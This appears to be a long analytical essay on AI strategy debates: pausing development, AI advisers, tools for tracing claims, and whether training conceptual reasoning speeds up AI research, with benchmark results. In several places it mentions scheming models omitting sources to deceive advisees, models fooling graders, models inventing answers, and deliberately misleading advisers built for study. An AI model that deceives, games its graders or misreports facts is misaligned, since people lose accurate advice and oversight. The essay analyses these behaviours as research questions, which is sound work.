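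Someone who is right about the risk may still not favour a pause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) calls for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He is responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who takes the risks seriously but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably end the current investment boom, which would be hard to restart, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to human survival.

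People who want a pause also disagree about how to get one. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, ranks a global pause first but opposes the idea that companies must stop unilaterally even if others keep racing. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause on its own and resume training if nobody followed.

A good adviser could help predict how long alignment will take, whether investors would return after a pause, and whether rivals would follow a company that stopped. These are questions of fact, though very hard ones. But wolajacy's preference for a risky future over one without superintelligence is partly a matter of values, so a more accurate forecast wouldn't refute it.

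### What would happen without a special effort

One commenter thought that Dai's plan needed little strategic competence. A model with decent general reasoning, if asked whether to slow down, might answer that people should do so unless they want to take a big risk, because leading experts disagree dramatically about whether alignment is on track. If so, ordinary AI progress will produce a model that can give this advice. But people could have reached the same conclusion themselves, so the advice would be less likely to change their minds.

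Goldhaber, too, expects strategic competence to largely follow general capability. Anthropic's results on choosing research steps fit that view, since nobody had to start a safety programme to produce them. Dai could reply that timing still matters, because advice about recursive self-improvement helps little once the process is well under way. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled researchers at running a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of people in choosing which goals to pursue. If that gap persists, AI could be doing most of the work of building its successor before it can give sound advice on whether to build it.

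Goldhaber thinks the work that would let people trust the advice won't happen by default. Someone has to test whether the advice is sound, audit the companies that train the advisers, and build institutions that rival governments would accept. He admits that it may be too hard to validate the advice or to tell honest developers from those who merely say their AI is truthful. He also worries that building trusted advisers could take much longer than building smarter ones.

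## The case for building tools for people rather than better models

One way to rely less on trusted AI advisers is to leave the judgment to people. AI would then do the work that good judgment depends on, such as finding and checking sources and laying out the arguments on each side.

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai called making AI better at strategy even more double-edged than making it better at philosophy. Improving people's strategic thinking seemed to him "more robustly good", but he saw no obvious way to do it. One reader replied that the trade-off would shrink if developers deliberately aimed to build AI tools that make people, and especially groups of people, better at strategy. The reader admitted that this sounds only subtly different from making AI itself better at strategy, but thought it would lead developers to build quite different things.

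Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes tools for strategic awareness. One would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine, with probabilities as good as a top human forecaster's. Another would write out the likely results of a course of action and let the user explore them.

The safety argument for such tools goes back to Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas* (2024). Finnveden, who also writes for Forethought, distinguishes making models more capable from making people better at drawing out and using the abilities models already have. He feels much better about the second. A misaligned model could probably use its abilities to seize power even if people hadn't drawn them out. Drawing them out shows people how dangerous the model is and lets them use those abilities to supervise AI.

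This argument assumes that scaffolding only draws out abilities the model already has, but some scaffolding adds new ones. Five copies of a model debating a question, for example, might reach answers that no single copy could. A misaligned model would have to run the debate itself to benefit, but an agent that can write and launch software could probably do so. In *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber still expects such systems to be easier to steer than models, because people can watch and regulate what agents send each other, while much of what happens inside a model is opaque.

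### From a claim to a decision

Oliver Sourbut and Goldhaber, both at the Future of Life Foundation, propose one such tool in *A Full Epistemic Stack* (2025). This infrastructure would let anyone trace a claim back to its origins. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), on collective epistemics, sets out the steps of a similar system.

Suppose a legislator's aide reads in a news story that AI progress has doubled in speed and that Congress must therefore pass a law this year. The tool first separates the claims. It marks the doubling as a factual claim the reporter took from someone else, and the need for a law as an opinion.

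Then it follows the citations. Say the story links to a blog post, which links to METR's assessment of Anthropic. The original claim is narrower than the story's. It covers only well-specified tasks at one company, and METR gave a wide range around it. Either the blog post or the news story left out those limits.

Next, the tool rates how much trust each link deserves, checking for circular citations and conflicts of interest. If twelve stories all rely on METR's figure, the tool counts them as one piece of evidence. The aide also learns that METR used Anthropic's models for free and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Sourbut and Goldhaber would also have the tool attach the surrounding debate, including METR's lower figure for models from all developers. The tool saves all this in a public database, where other people can endorse or dispute each link.

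Sourbut and Goldhaber want the final assessment to happen separately, in whatever application the reader uses. They think some earlier projects failed to spread because they imposed explicit probabilities or rigid rules on people who reason differently. The aide might decide that the evidence justifies a hearing this year, but not a law that assumes the whole field has doubled its pace.

None of these steps requires retraining a model. Sourbut and Goldhaber write, "The epistemic power is in the process, not in the AI." But some of the steps produce material that could improve models later.

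| Step | What the aide gains | What could make models more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the story into claims | Fact separated from opinion | A model that developers train to do this, though the skill is narrow |
| Following citations | The original estimate and its limits | Better search agents, if current ones aren't good enough |
| Rating the links | A sense of which evidence to rely on | Expert ratings, which can test the tool's scores or train a model's judgment |
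| Saving the results | A cheaper search and a record that others can challenge | A large stock of checked claims and arguments to look up or train on |
| Deciding | A better-informed choice | Nothing |

The expert ratings and the database matter most here, because developers lack carefully judged arguments. Forethought suggests that the first customers might be developers of AI systems that look up information before they answer. These systems would become more reliable without any change to the underlying model.

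The database also makes the tool affordable. Forethought estimated the cost of a related tool that flags misleading rhetoric in everything a person reads. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each, reads 600 sentences an hour. If the tool queries a model five times per sentence and each query takes 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), an hour of reading uses 3 million tokens. At late-2025 prices, that cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars. Few people would pay this for their own reading, but the cost is small when split among thousands of readers of the same text.

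Forethought warns that errors accumulate when a system applies a model repeatedly. If a model judges each link correctly 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all five links in a chain right only 77 percent of the time. At 99 percent per link, that rises to 95 percent. So people who build tools for current models still have a reason to want better ones.

Tracing also helps less with conceptual questions. A commenter on another Forethought essay, about how AI could improve or damage people's understanding, says that AI helps mainly by making clerical checking abundant, and much less by having insights. Another reader of that essay complained that AI still can't reliably tell whether a paper in an unfamiliar field reaches reasonable conclusions. A tracing tool could confirm that the paper describes its sources correctly, but if its conclusion rests on an argument,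 someone still has to judge the argument. The tool can at least show which objections people have raised and whether anyone has answered them.

### Work that more computing power won't replace

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects a lot of work that improves AI's epistemics in the short run not to matter after a couple of years. He gives two reasons. The first is the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods built on human know-how tend to lose to general methods that use more computing power. The second is that companies will spend far more on anything they badly want, such as better agents. He therefore looks for durable projects, which address problems that more computing power won't solve by default and that industry has little incentive to work on.

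A forecasting tool might make a model first estimate how often similar events happen and then adjust that estimate in fixed steps. Finnveden expects future systems to move freely between such considerations, which would make the fixed steps useless. He prefers methods that improve as computing gets cheaper, such as having AI write and resolve huge numbers of forecasting questions. He also suggests training models only on text from before a certain date, so that researchers can test which kinds of reasoning predict events years ahead. This takes preparation, because it is surprisingly hard to establish when someone wrote or last changed a web page, and a developer who wants to train a model on history in chronological order must decide to do so before an expensive training run begins.

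Researchers can't do the same with people, who remember the past three years. To study how AI advice affects human forecasts, they may have to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, so Finnveden thinks these experiments may need to start soon. In one version, a team makes AI advisers as subtly misleading as it can, and researchers see whether the people taking the advice notice.

The aim of building tools that last conflicts somewhat with the aim of leaving models unchanged. The projects that gain most from cheap computing generate training data, which makes the model a better forecaster. Scaffolding leaves the model unchanged but soon becomes outdated, and Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* gives this as a reason to favour good datasets over scaffolding for a particular model. Work on people and institutions serves both aims better. For example, more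 computing power can't give an independent evaluator a long public record of honest reports, and that record would do little to make a model more capable.

Finnveden sees some use even in tools that will go out of date, because an impressive demonstration might persuade AI companies and governments to invest earlier. He especially wants these groups to be well informed. He writes that his estimate of the risk of AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about that risk, since the vast majority of powerful people don't want a takeover. This is one person's guess, and a tool would reduce the risk this way only if decision-makers believed it and could act on what they learned.

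### What becomes scarce when AI builds the tools

In *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026), written for Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden ask what happens to this work once AI can do most of it. Today, a good tool needs a capable model and people willing to work hard on developing it. As AI takes over design, programming and testing, anyone with a large computing budget could build strong tools quickly. The scarce things would then be computing power, people's trust, and ways of telling whether a tool leads its users towards the truth.

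Suppose a small team can build a tool for tracking misinformation in one year, and a year later AI can build a better one in a week. The team's software is then useful for only a year. If hardly anyone adopts it, most of the work is wasted. But if a million people come to rely on it, they may still trust the team when everybody can build such tools, and the team can have AI rewrite the software. The case for starting early therefore depends on whether the team gains something that outlasts the code, such as users' trust.

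Forethought also wants people to begin work that extra AI labour may not speed up much, such as collecting human judgments about what wise decisions look like, or recording researchers' internal discussions so that AI can later learn to do similar research. It also suggests designing self-play, in which a model improves by practising against itself, so that the model gets better at finding the truth as computing power grows. Models may be able to learn a great deal from a good design before they can invent one. But self-play changes the model, so this suggestion brings back the risk of a capabilities externality.

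Another of Finnveden's reasons for starting early is that in many controversies nobody knows yet which side AI-based methods will support, so both sides might agree to give weight to a method they consider fair. Once the method produces an unwelcome answer, the losing side has a reason to call it unreliable. For example, an AI company may find it easier to endorse an independent forecaster today than after that forecaster has said the company's next model is too dangerous to build.

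The work to do now depends on the tool. Forecasting tools can gain trust through their track records, and Forethought thinks the most useful early work on them may be preparing data. Tools that track misinformation are more urgent. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgment and expertise, which responsible groups tend to have more of. With automation, the main requirement would be computing power, which irresponsible groups can also buy.

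Forethought worries that people might adopt tools for conceptual research too easily, before anyone can tell whether an explanation clarifies a problem or only feels satisfying. For these tools, it is sensible to prepare by working out how to evaluate them, and rushing to attract users early could do harm. This exception is important because conceptual questions are the most disputed.

Forethought would like the organisations building these tools to have plenty of money and incentives to serve the public, but expects few to have both. It suggests that poorer organisations with better incentives could publicly evaluate the tools that richer ones build. That wouldn't help people who can't afford the good tools. A reader of Forethought's essay on the benefits and harms expects the best AI to stay much more expensive than what most people use, and expects those who can pay for it to take resources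 from everyone else.

### When people trust the wrong tool

Building tools early can also leave people stuck with a bad one, which Forethought calls "trust lock-in". A mediocre tool could win users before better ones exist, then keep them by recommending itself over its rivals. Someone with a political agenda could also present a manipulative tool as neutral. Forethought isn't convinced that building tools earlier makes this more likely, because some tool will be first anyway. It also thinks it would be bad if the people most worried about lock-in let others get there first. This is a good reply when a less careful rival is about to launch. Otherwise, a careful group's mediocre tool could also keep people from adopting a better one.

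A tool can also mislead people without anyone intending it. Training on whatever users find helpful may produce the convincing errors that worry Demski. Having other AI systems judge the answers doesn't solve this problem, because small errors in the first judge could grow in the systems that learn from it. Finnveden also worries that some people may ask their personal AI assistants to protect them from views they find reprehensible, and may never find out if one of those views is correct.

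Tools reduce but don't remove the need to trust the model. Finnveden points out that if an AI justifies its answer solidly enough, it matters less why the AI wrote it. The aide who opens METR's assessment and reads the relevant passage doesn't have to trust the tool's account of it. But a scheming model could leave out the one source that would have changed the aide's mind, and a justification for a philosophical claim may be as hard to check as the claim itself. In Finnveden's view, if people believe bad forecasts in the experiment with misleading advisers, developers should assume that a scheming AI could deceive them about the long-term future.

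Dai raised a different danger in the discussion of Forethought's April essay. AI company leaders might read about these measures, decide that the problem doesn't seem so hard, and press ahead without realising how much risk remains. One of the essay's writers replied that people don't usually mistake a list of promising measures for a complete solution. The writer hoped for a good outcome partly through such measures and partly through luck, and knew of no steps that would predictably give high confidence in one. Dai still wanted a sentence or two about the remaining risk. He argued that readers of an article on AI and epistemics, unlike readers of one on climate change, probably don't already know the overall shape of the problem.

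### People who don't want to check

The comment about clerical checking also treats good understanding as roughly the product of how much people try to see clearly and how well they can. AI tools mostly improve people's ability, but the commenter suspects that most of the problem is how little they try, because people who feel threatened or can't tell what is true retreat into believing whatever holds their group together. A flood of fakes can cause this retreat even if nobody believes any of them.

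Sourbut and Goldhaber agree that uptake is plausibly the biggest challenge, and they list many earlier projects that achieved very little. One of their readers expected most people to keep scrolling through TikTok even if healthier social media were available. Another warned that political interests usually capture projects that claim to improve public reasoning.

Their main hope is that most people won't need to check anything themselves, as long as everyone knows that AI assistants can. Forethought likewise expects most of the benefit to come from making dishonesty unattractive. If someone gains *G* from a lie that goes unnoticed and loses *L* when it is exposed, they lose on average once the chance of exposure is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). With invented values of 1 for *G* and 4 for *L*, that threshold is 20 percent. If the public hardly cares and *L* is only 0.25, it rises to 80 percent.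 Tools can make exposure more likely, but they can't by themselves make people punish a liar. This is one way to understand Forethought's view that a society can settle into either a high-honesty or a low-honesty state.

### Tools in the hands of AI developers

Decisions about advanced AI involve far fewer people, so a tool could affect them without a mass audience. But some of those people work at AI companies, which would also use the tool to build AI. Herd, commenting on Forethought's essay, repeats Byrnes's objection that better reasoning also makes AI more capable, since good research is largely good epistemics. But Herd doubts that capabilities have to increase as much as reasoning improves.

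Forethought's sketches include a tool that shows managers whose predictions are worth listening to, and another that identifies which features make a study likely to replicate. Either could help an AI company choose its next experiments. Finnveden wants some of this work to start inside AI companies, partly so that their staff have good advice. If a company adopts a tool within weeks and a legislature takes two years to approve it, the tool speeds up AI research before it helps the legislature, even if it is equally useful to both.

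Developers can also train a model to work without the scaffolding, much as they trained models to reason step by step without being prompted. When a debate procedure reliably produces better answers, its transcripts are examples of good reasoning, and a model trained on them may no longer need the procedure. Toolmakers could prevent this by keeping their transcripts and ratings private. But outsiders need to inspect those records to know whether they can trust the tool, and once the records are public, AI companies can train on them.

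## Whether better conceptual reasoning raises general capability

Training a model on good records of argument might improve only its judgment of arguments, or it might also make the model better at AI research. The number of months by which a project brings danger forward, *d*, depends mostly on how much the model's ability to do AI research improves along with its judgment.

### The claim that both kinds of research share bottlenecks

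A critic of differential acceleration on LessWrong compared the faults that make current AI bad at AI research with those that make it bad at alignment research, and found them similar. In both fields, models reason poorly about messy concepts and become unreliable when nobody can check their answers. The critic grants that alignment seems to need more philosophical breakthroughs, and that a narrow skill such as moral philosophy would do less for AI research, but worries about the general ability to reason without ground truth. Someone has to think of a design for continual learning, or for a model with lasting memory, before any experiment can test it. The critic expects coming up with such designs to take mainly the kind of thinking that supporters want to improve.

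That would explain why getting better AI help a day sooner might also bring the danger a day sooner, as Byrnes argues. But a reader of the critic's essay couldn't see how models meant to reason only about as well as human philosophers would produce the next advance comparable to the attention mechanism (a central component of today's language models). To this reader, progress in capabilities seemed to depend on narrower engineering skills, such as scaling up training pipelines.

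Opponents of the work disagree about this. williawa calls weakness in conceptual reasoning "almost orthogonal to overall capabilities", meaning nearly independent of them, and objects to the work because of scheming. If conceptual reasoning is nearly independent, improving it should do little for AI research, which weakens the objection that the work would raise general capability. If it overlaps heavily with general capability, ordinary progress will soon remove the weakness that williawa thinks is keeping models safe, which weakens the objection about scheming.

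Oesterheld first replies to the critic that some philosophical questions have no bearing on predictions about the world, such as those about moral philosophy, the foundations of decision theory, and what an aligned AI should aim at. A model could get much better at these without getting better at predicting how an experiment will turn out. The reply is convincing for these questions, but they are only part of what Redwood Research wants. Whether a training method will keep some future system honest is a question about what will happen, even if nobody can test it yet, and so are most questions of strategy.

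He also doubts that training data on one subject affects much else. Capabilities researchers have told him that training on a particular type of task usually doesn't generalise far at smaller scales. When he proposes a dataset for philosophy, they often say it is too far from what people use models for to help much. He names exceptions, including training models to follow instructions and pretraining, which generalises very well but takes an enormous amount of varied text. He says he isn't an expert on this.

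His example of teaching a model Ainu shows how a model can gain a missing skill while its other skills stay the same. He also imagines a model that never had to do elaborate mathematics in training texts about consciousness. It might then fail at mathematics whenever consciousness came up, but a few examples would fix this because the model already knows the mathematics. His team saw something similar while writing questions on decision theory. Older Claude models sometimes justified a choice on the grounds that zero is greater than one, a kind of mistake he doesn't remember them making elsewhere. If much of models' weakness in philosophy is like this, training would mostly teach them to apply skills they already have to a new subject, and would do little for AI research.

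Finally, Oesterheld replies that training on checkable answers already improves general skills more than training on conceptual questions would. To train creativity, for example, a developer can have a model attempt mathematics problems a billion times and use a program to find and reward the rare attempt that contains a clever new idea. Nobody could find the one original essay among a billion on free will, so training on those essays would reinforce noise or teach the model to fool its grader. A developer who wanted more creative AI researchers would therefore start with checkable tasks. For the same reason, he expects weaker methods, such as having one model grade another's answers, to be more useful for philosophy than for fields where a program can grade answers.

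This reply is weaker for the expensive parts of AI research. A program can quickly test whether a change makes code run faster, but it can't try a billion new architectures if each trial takes a large training run, so a company would pay a lot for a model that could judge ideas before anyone tests them.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

Step-by-step prompting is the best-known case of a small trick with broad effects. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems, and one OpenAI model went from solving about 18 percent of them to about 79 percent. Developers later trained models to reason at length without the prompt. The LessWrong critic takes this as a warning that a technique for drawing out philosophical reasoning could spread in the same way. But the trick had little to do with arithmetic itself, so it provides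 little evidence about the effects of supplying better material on one subject.

*Logic-RL* (2025), by Xie and colleagues, comes closer. They trained a fairly small model on about 5,000 puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out which is which. The model then did better on competition mathematics, which wasn't part of that training. So gains in reasoning can transfer to another task, even with little training data. But the two tasks are similar, since both require a long chain of deductions that ends in a definite answer.

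Studies covering more subjects have found that gains transfer less consistently. Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics did not transfer the gain to other fields. Gains transferred better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions. Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared six fields and found that training in other fields readily improved mathematics, code and science, which models see a lot of in pretraining, while improving at logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables required training on those tasks. AI research consists largely of code, mathematics and science, so if the pattern also holds for training in philosophy, AI research may be easier to improve by accident than most other skills.

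None of these studies trained a model on philosophy. The nearest evidence concerns the reverse question, whether training on checkable subjects improves reasoning about philosophy. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) used an early version of LMCA to have models rate critiques of philosophical and other positions, and compared the models' ratings with a human expert's. They made ten comparisons, either between the same model with and without a "thinking" mode or between two closely related models, only one of which was built for long reasoning. Thinking lowered the error in six cases, raised it in three and made no difference in one, and the changes were generally small compared with the margin of error. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that the training doesn't generalise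 to conceptual questions.

This supports Oesterheld's view that the skills are partly separate, with some reservations. The models date from 2025. For several of them, the researchers only switched thinking mode on or off, and a model trained on mathematics keeps what it learned when that mode is off. Transfer between the skills may also be stronger in one direction than the other.

### What the Conceptual Reasoning Index measures

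The three-test index that Cooper and colleagues published in August 2026 makes it possible to compare conceptual reasoning with general capability across many models.

| Test | Material that counts | Weight | Source of the standard | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 1,461 arguments against 560 positions | 60% | 2,140 ratings by human experts | about 85 |
| ACCoRD | 567 consistency checks | 20% | Logic, with human approval of each check | 100 |
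| DTBench | 407 multiple-choice questions | 20% | Answers by Oesterheld, validated by Cooper | about 100 |

The weights give the whole index a ceiling of 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. A model that guesses at random scores 0.

A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. One item contains a short argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". A model has to notice that this objection fails because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The flaw is in the second premise, which guarantees that her moral beliefs are true. Three human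 raters gave the objection between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight.

Cooper and colleagues call this a typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models a few rated examples first can make them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes. That fits Oesterheld's belief that models already have some of the ability they seem to lack.

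ACCoRD began with close to 14,000 consistency checks of 18 types, which models wrote and an automated process screened. Only the 567 that the researchers themselves approved count towards the index. DTBench is nearly saturated, since Claude Fable 5 answers 98 percent of its questions correctly. Cooper and colleagues expect LMCA to start to saturate around August 2027, based on a loose extrapolation.

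On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 ± 2.1, about 17 points below the ceiling. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led many general tests by November.

### Rising with general capability, mostly

The index has risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and general capability has risen similarly. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its broad Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Cooper and colleagues found that a company's newer models usually judged arguments better than its older ones, and its larger models better than its smaller ones, much as on public leaderboards.

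Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash are exceptions to the pattern. They were their companies' strongest models on many outside tests in August, but each scored lower on the index than another model from the same company. Refusals alone don't explain Fable 5's result, because the researchers substituted answers from Opus 5 whenever Fable 5 refused a question. Something other than general strength evidently affects the scores, but it is harder to say how much, because a model can lose first place by a point or two and the margins of error are about that wide.

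Part of the rise might also come from models recognising the researchers' writing style. Cooper and colleagues warn that long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, while critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, so a model that can tell them apart could score well without following the argument. Nobody has shown that newer models do this, but they would presumably be better at it.

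### Judging research proposals

Progress looks quite different on a test closer to alignment research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

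Even experts found this hard. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion, counting only judgments in which the researcher was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another expert would agree on these 77 percent of the time.

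The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60 percent of the pairs. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce, the lowest at about 41 percent. Opus 5, which leads the Conceptual Reasoning Index, scored near chance. Both tests concern judgment that no program can check, so either this judgment is not a single skill or at least one of the tests measures something else as well.

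Some of the failures on TASTE look like bad habits. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's estimate of which was better by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If that figure and its overall 60 percent come from the same setup, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. A model that couldn't judge would get half of them right, so Fable 5 was probably preferring the wrong thing fairly consistently. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

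With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by plus or minus about 10 points. The experts' judgments are also rough, because they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Still, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. General capability can apparently improve a lot without producing this kind of judgment.

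A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is one of the top two models on Epoch's general index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the model very intelligent and very unwise. He mostly means that it is bad at working out what the user wanted and good at producing what an AI grader will like. That is a different fault from misjudging research proposals, though the two might have the same cause.

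Judgment about experiments seems to have improved much faster. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' taste in experimental research with that of human experts. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses of such taste in which AI has overtaken human experts at directing its own research, after a series of three-month doublings that began in December 2025. Taken with the TASTE results, this counts against the shared-bottleneck claim, because AI systems seem to be gaining the judgment that AI research needs even though leading models did little better than chance at assessing safety proposals.

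The critic could reply that designing an experiment is the part of research judgment with the best feedback, and that choosing what to study is still a problem everywhere. Some evidence supports this. In their own test, Hall and Myers found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 in four fields and compared their proposals with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of people in both the ideas they proposed and the literature they cited, though a good idea that no person had thought of would also score poorly on this measure. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot unsound proposals in machine learning, found them persistently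 too optimistic.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence. If models fall short because they choose poor questions, a remedy developed for alignment could also help AI companies. If they fall short because they make mistakes in long projects, getting better at philosophy would help them much less. The results so far fit either explanation.

### Whether training on checkable answers narrows a model

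Some people suspect that the usual training for mathematics and code makes models worse at philosophy. If so, the two kinds of skill would partly conflict, and a developer could improve one by training less for the other. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* sets out the argument. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that a developer saves partway through training.

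The training may narrow the range of ideas a model produces. In some experiments with open models, a version trained on checkable answers solved more problems than the original when each got one attempt per problem, but fewer when each got many. The training had made the rewarded solutions much more likely and some others too rare to appear. Other researchers dispute this and report that longer, more carefully run training expands what a model can solve. Narrowing also occurs at other stages of training, and some of it is welcome, since a model that stops giving bad answers will give a smaller variety of answers overall.

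Another concern is that models learn never to admit uncertainty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with probability *p* of guessing correctly earns *p* on average by guessing, so guessing is never worse and nearly always better. If a wrong answer lost *x* points, guessing would raise the average score only when *p* was above *x*/(1 + *x*), or 50 percent if *x* is 1. OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33 percent of factual questions about people, compared with 16 percent for the earlier o1. A good answer in philosophy often begins by rejecting the question, and a model that has learned always to answer would be bad at that.

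Models also learn skills that philosophy needs from the same training, such as keeping a long argument coherent and checking its steps. The training may also suppress ideas without erasing them, because people can recover some of the variety by sampling many answers or asking for several at once. The Conceptual Reasoning Index rose steadily as developers came to rely on this training, which is evidence against the strongest version of the worry. But the index covers only how well models judge other people's arguments, and a model could get better at that while having fewer ideas. Cooper and colleagues have yet to add a measure of how well models come up with their own arguments.

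If an earlier checkpoint were better at philosophy than the finished model, developers could continue its training separately and give safety researchers access to it. Such a model would probably be worse than the finished one at code and mathematics. It would be close to an ideal example of what the LessWrong critic asked to see, a narrow skill improved without a general method behind it. So far nobody seems to have compared earlier checkpoints with finished models on philosophy.

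### Why a correlation can't answer the question

Researchers have an established way to check whether a safety test really measures general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues collected many models' scores on a range of capability tests. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to reduce these scores to one number per model that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. They then calculated how closely scores on each safety test correlated with that number. The correlation was high for some tests, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such general progress as progress on safety.

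Cooper and colleagues made this comparison informally, noting that their ranking of models resembled general leaderboards. No one appears to have published the full calculation for the Conceptual Reasoning Index. It would be easy, since Epoch AI already takes LMCA scores from the public leaderboard and publishes many general scores.

The correlation would almost certainly be high, partly because any two scores that rise steadily over the same two years will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. It would be more useful to compare models released at about the same time and check whether those that do unusually well on the index for their general strength have anything in common.

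Even then, the method doesn't directly test the shared-bottleneck claim. Suppose one point of general progress raises conceptual reasoning by *m* points, and one point of conceptual reasoning gained through special training raises general capability by *n* points. The correlation mostly reflects *m*, while the claim is about *n*. People who get fitter usually swim and run faster, so swimming and running times correlate, but lessons in swimming technique do little for running. A high *m* would suggest that outsiders don't need to work on conceptual reasoning, because ordinary progress will improve it, but their work would bring danger closer only if *n* were high.

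### An experiment that could measure the effect

Estimating *n* requires improving conceptual reasoning in one copy of a model and seeing what else changes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a study of training that shapes a model's character, already contains the measurement half of this method. It used part of LMCA as one of its tests. Models rated 747 critiques, and the researchers measured how far the ratings were from an expert's, usually giving the overall rating half of the weight. An experiment on spillover would train models to do well on such a test and then look for changes in their other skills.

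A laboratory could start with four copies of the same model. It would leave the first alone and train the second on expert ratings of arguments. It would train the third on the same arguments with the ratings shuffled, to separate the effect of training on this kind of text from the effect of learning good judgment. The fourth would get an equal amount of training on mathematics and code. All four would then rate new arguments on new subjects, preferably written and rated by different people, so that a copy couldn't succeed by recognising the researchers' style. The laboratory would also test all four on AI research, including designing experiments and choosing research questions.

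If the second copy improved at philosophy but not at AI research, Oesterheld would be right about this kind of data. If it improved at both and the third copy didn't, the critic would have a first example of a shared bottleneck. The fourth copy would test the narrowing argument, particularly if each copy also had to produce its own arguments in the tests.

Converting the gains into months of ordinary progress would make them comparable. Suppose the second copy gained as much on the Conceptual Reasoning Index as models usually gain in six months. The table gives three invented results for Epoch's general index, which rises by 14 points a year.

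| Rise in general capability | Equivalent ordinary progress | Conceptual months per general month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | about 13 days | about 14 |
| 2 points | about 7 weeks | 3.5 |
| 7 points | 6 months | 1 |

The middle row is close to the three-to-one ratio that one participant suggested in the debate about slop, and the last row matches Byrnes's view. The conversion is crude because danger depends on skill at AI research and at acquiring power, which a broad index may measure poorly. A laboratory should base its final estimate on tests of those skills.

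Small effects would be hard to detect. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, is about five points wide, equivalent to more than four months of progress at the current rate. Giving all the copies the same questions would remove some of this noise, and repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

A bigger problem is that the spillover may depend on model size. Oesterheld's informants were describing smaller scales when they said that narrow training doesn't generalise far. In 2022, step-by-step prompting helped large models a great deal but did little for small ones. The laboratory would have to repeat the experiment on larger and larger models to see whether the spillover grows. Only the leading companies and their partners could do this near the frontier, where the answer matters most.

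## Whether better reasoning makes misaligned models more dangerous

Training models in conceptual reasoning might be a mistake even if it does nothing for AI research. williawa's main objection concerns what an already somewhat misaligned model would do once it could reason well. The Redwood team expects better conceptual reasoning to speed up safety research more than it speeds up scheming, while williawa expects the opposite.

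### From a stray motive to a plan

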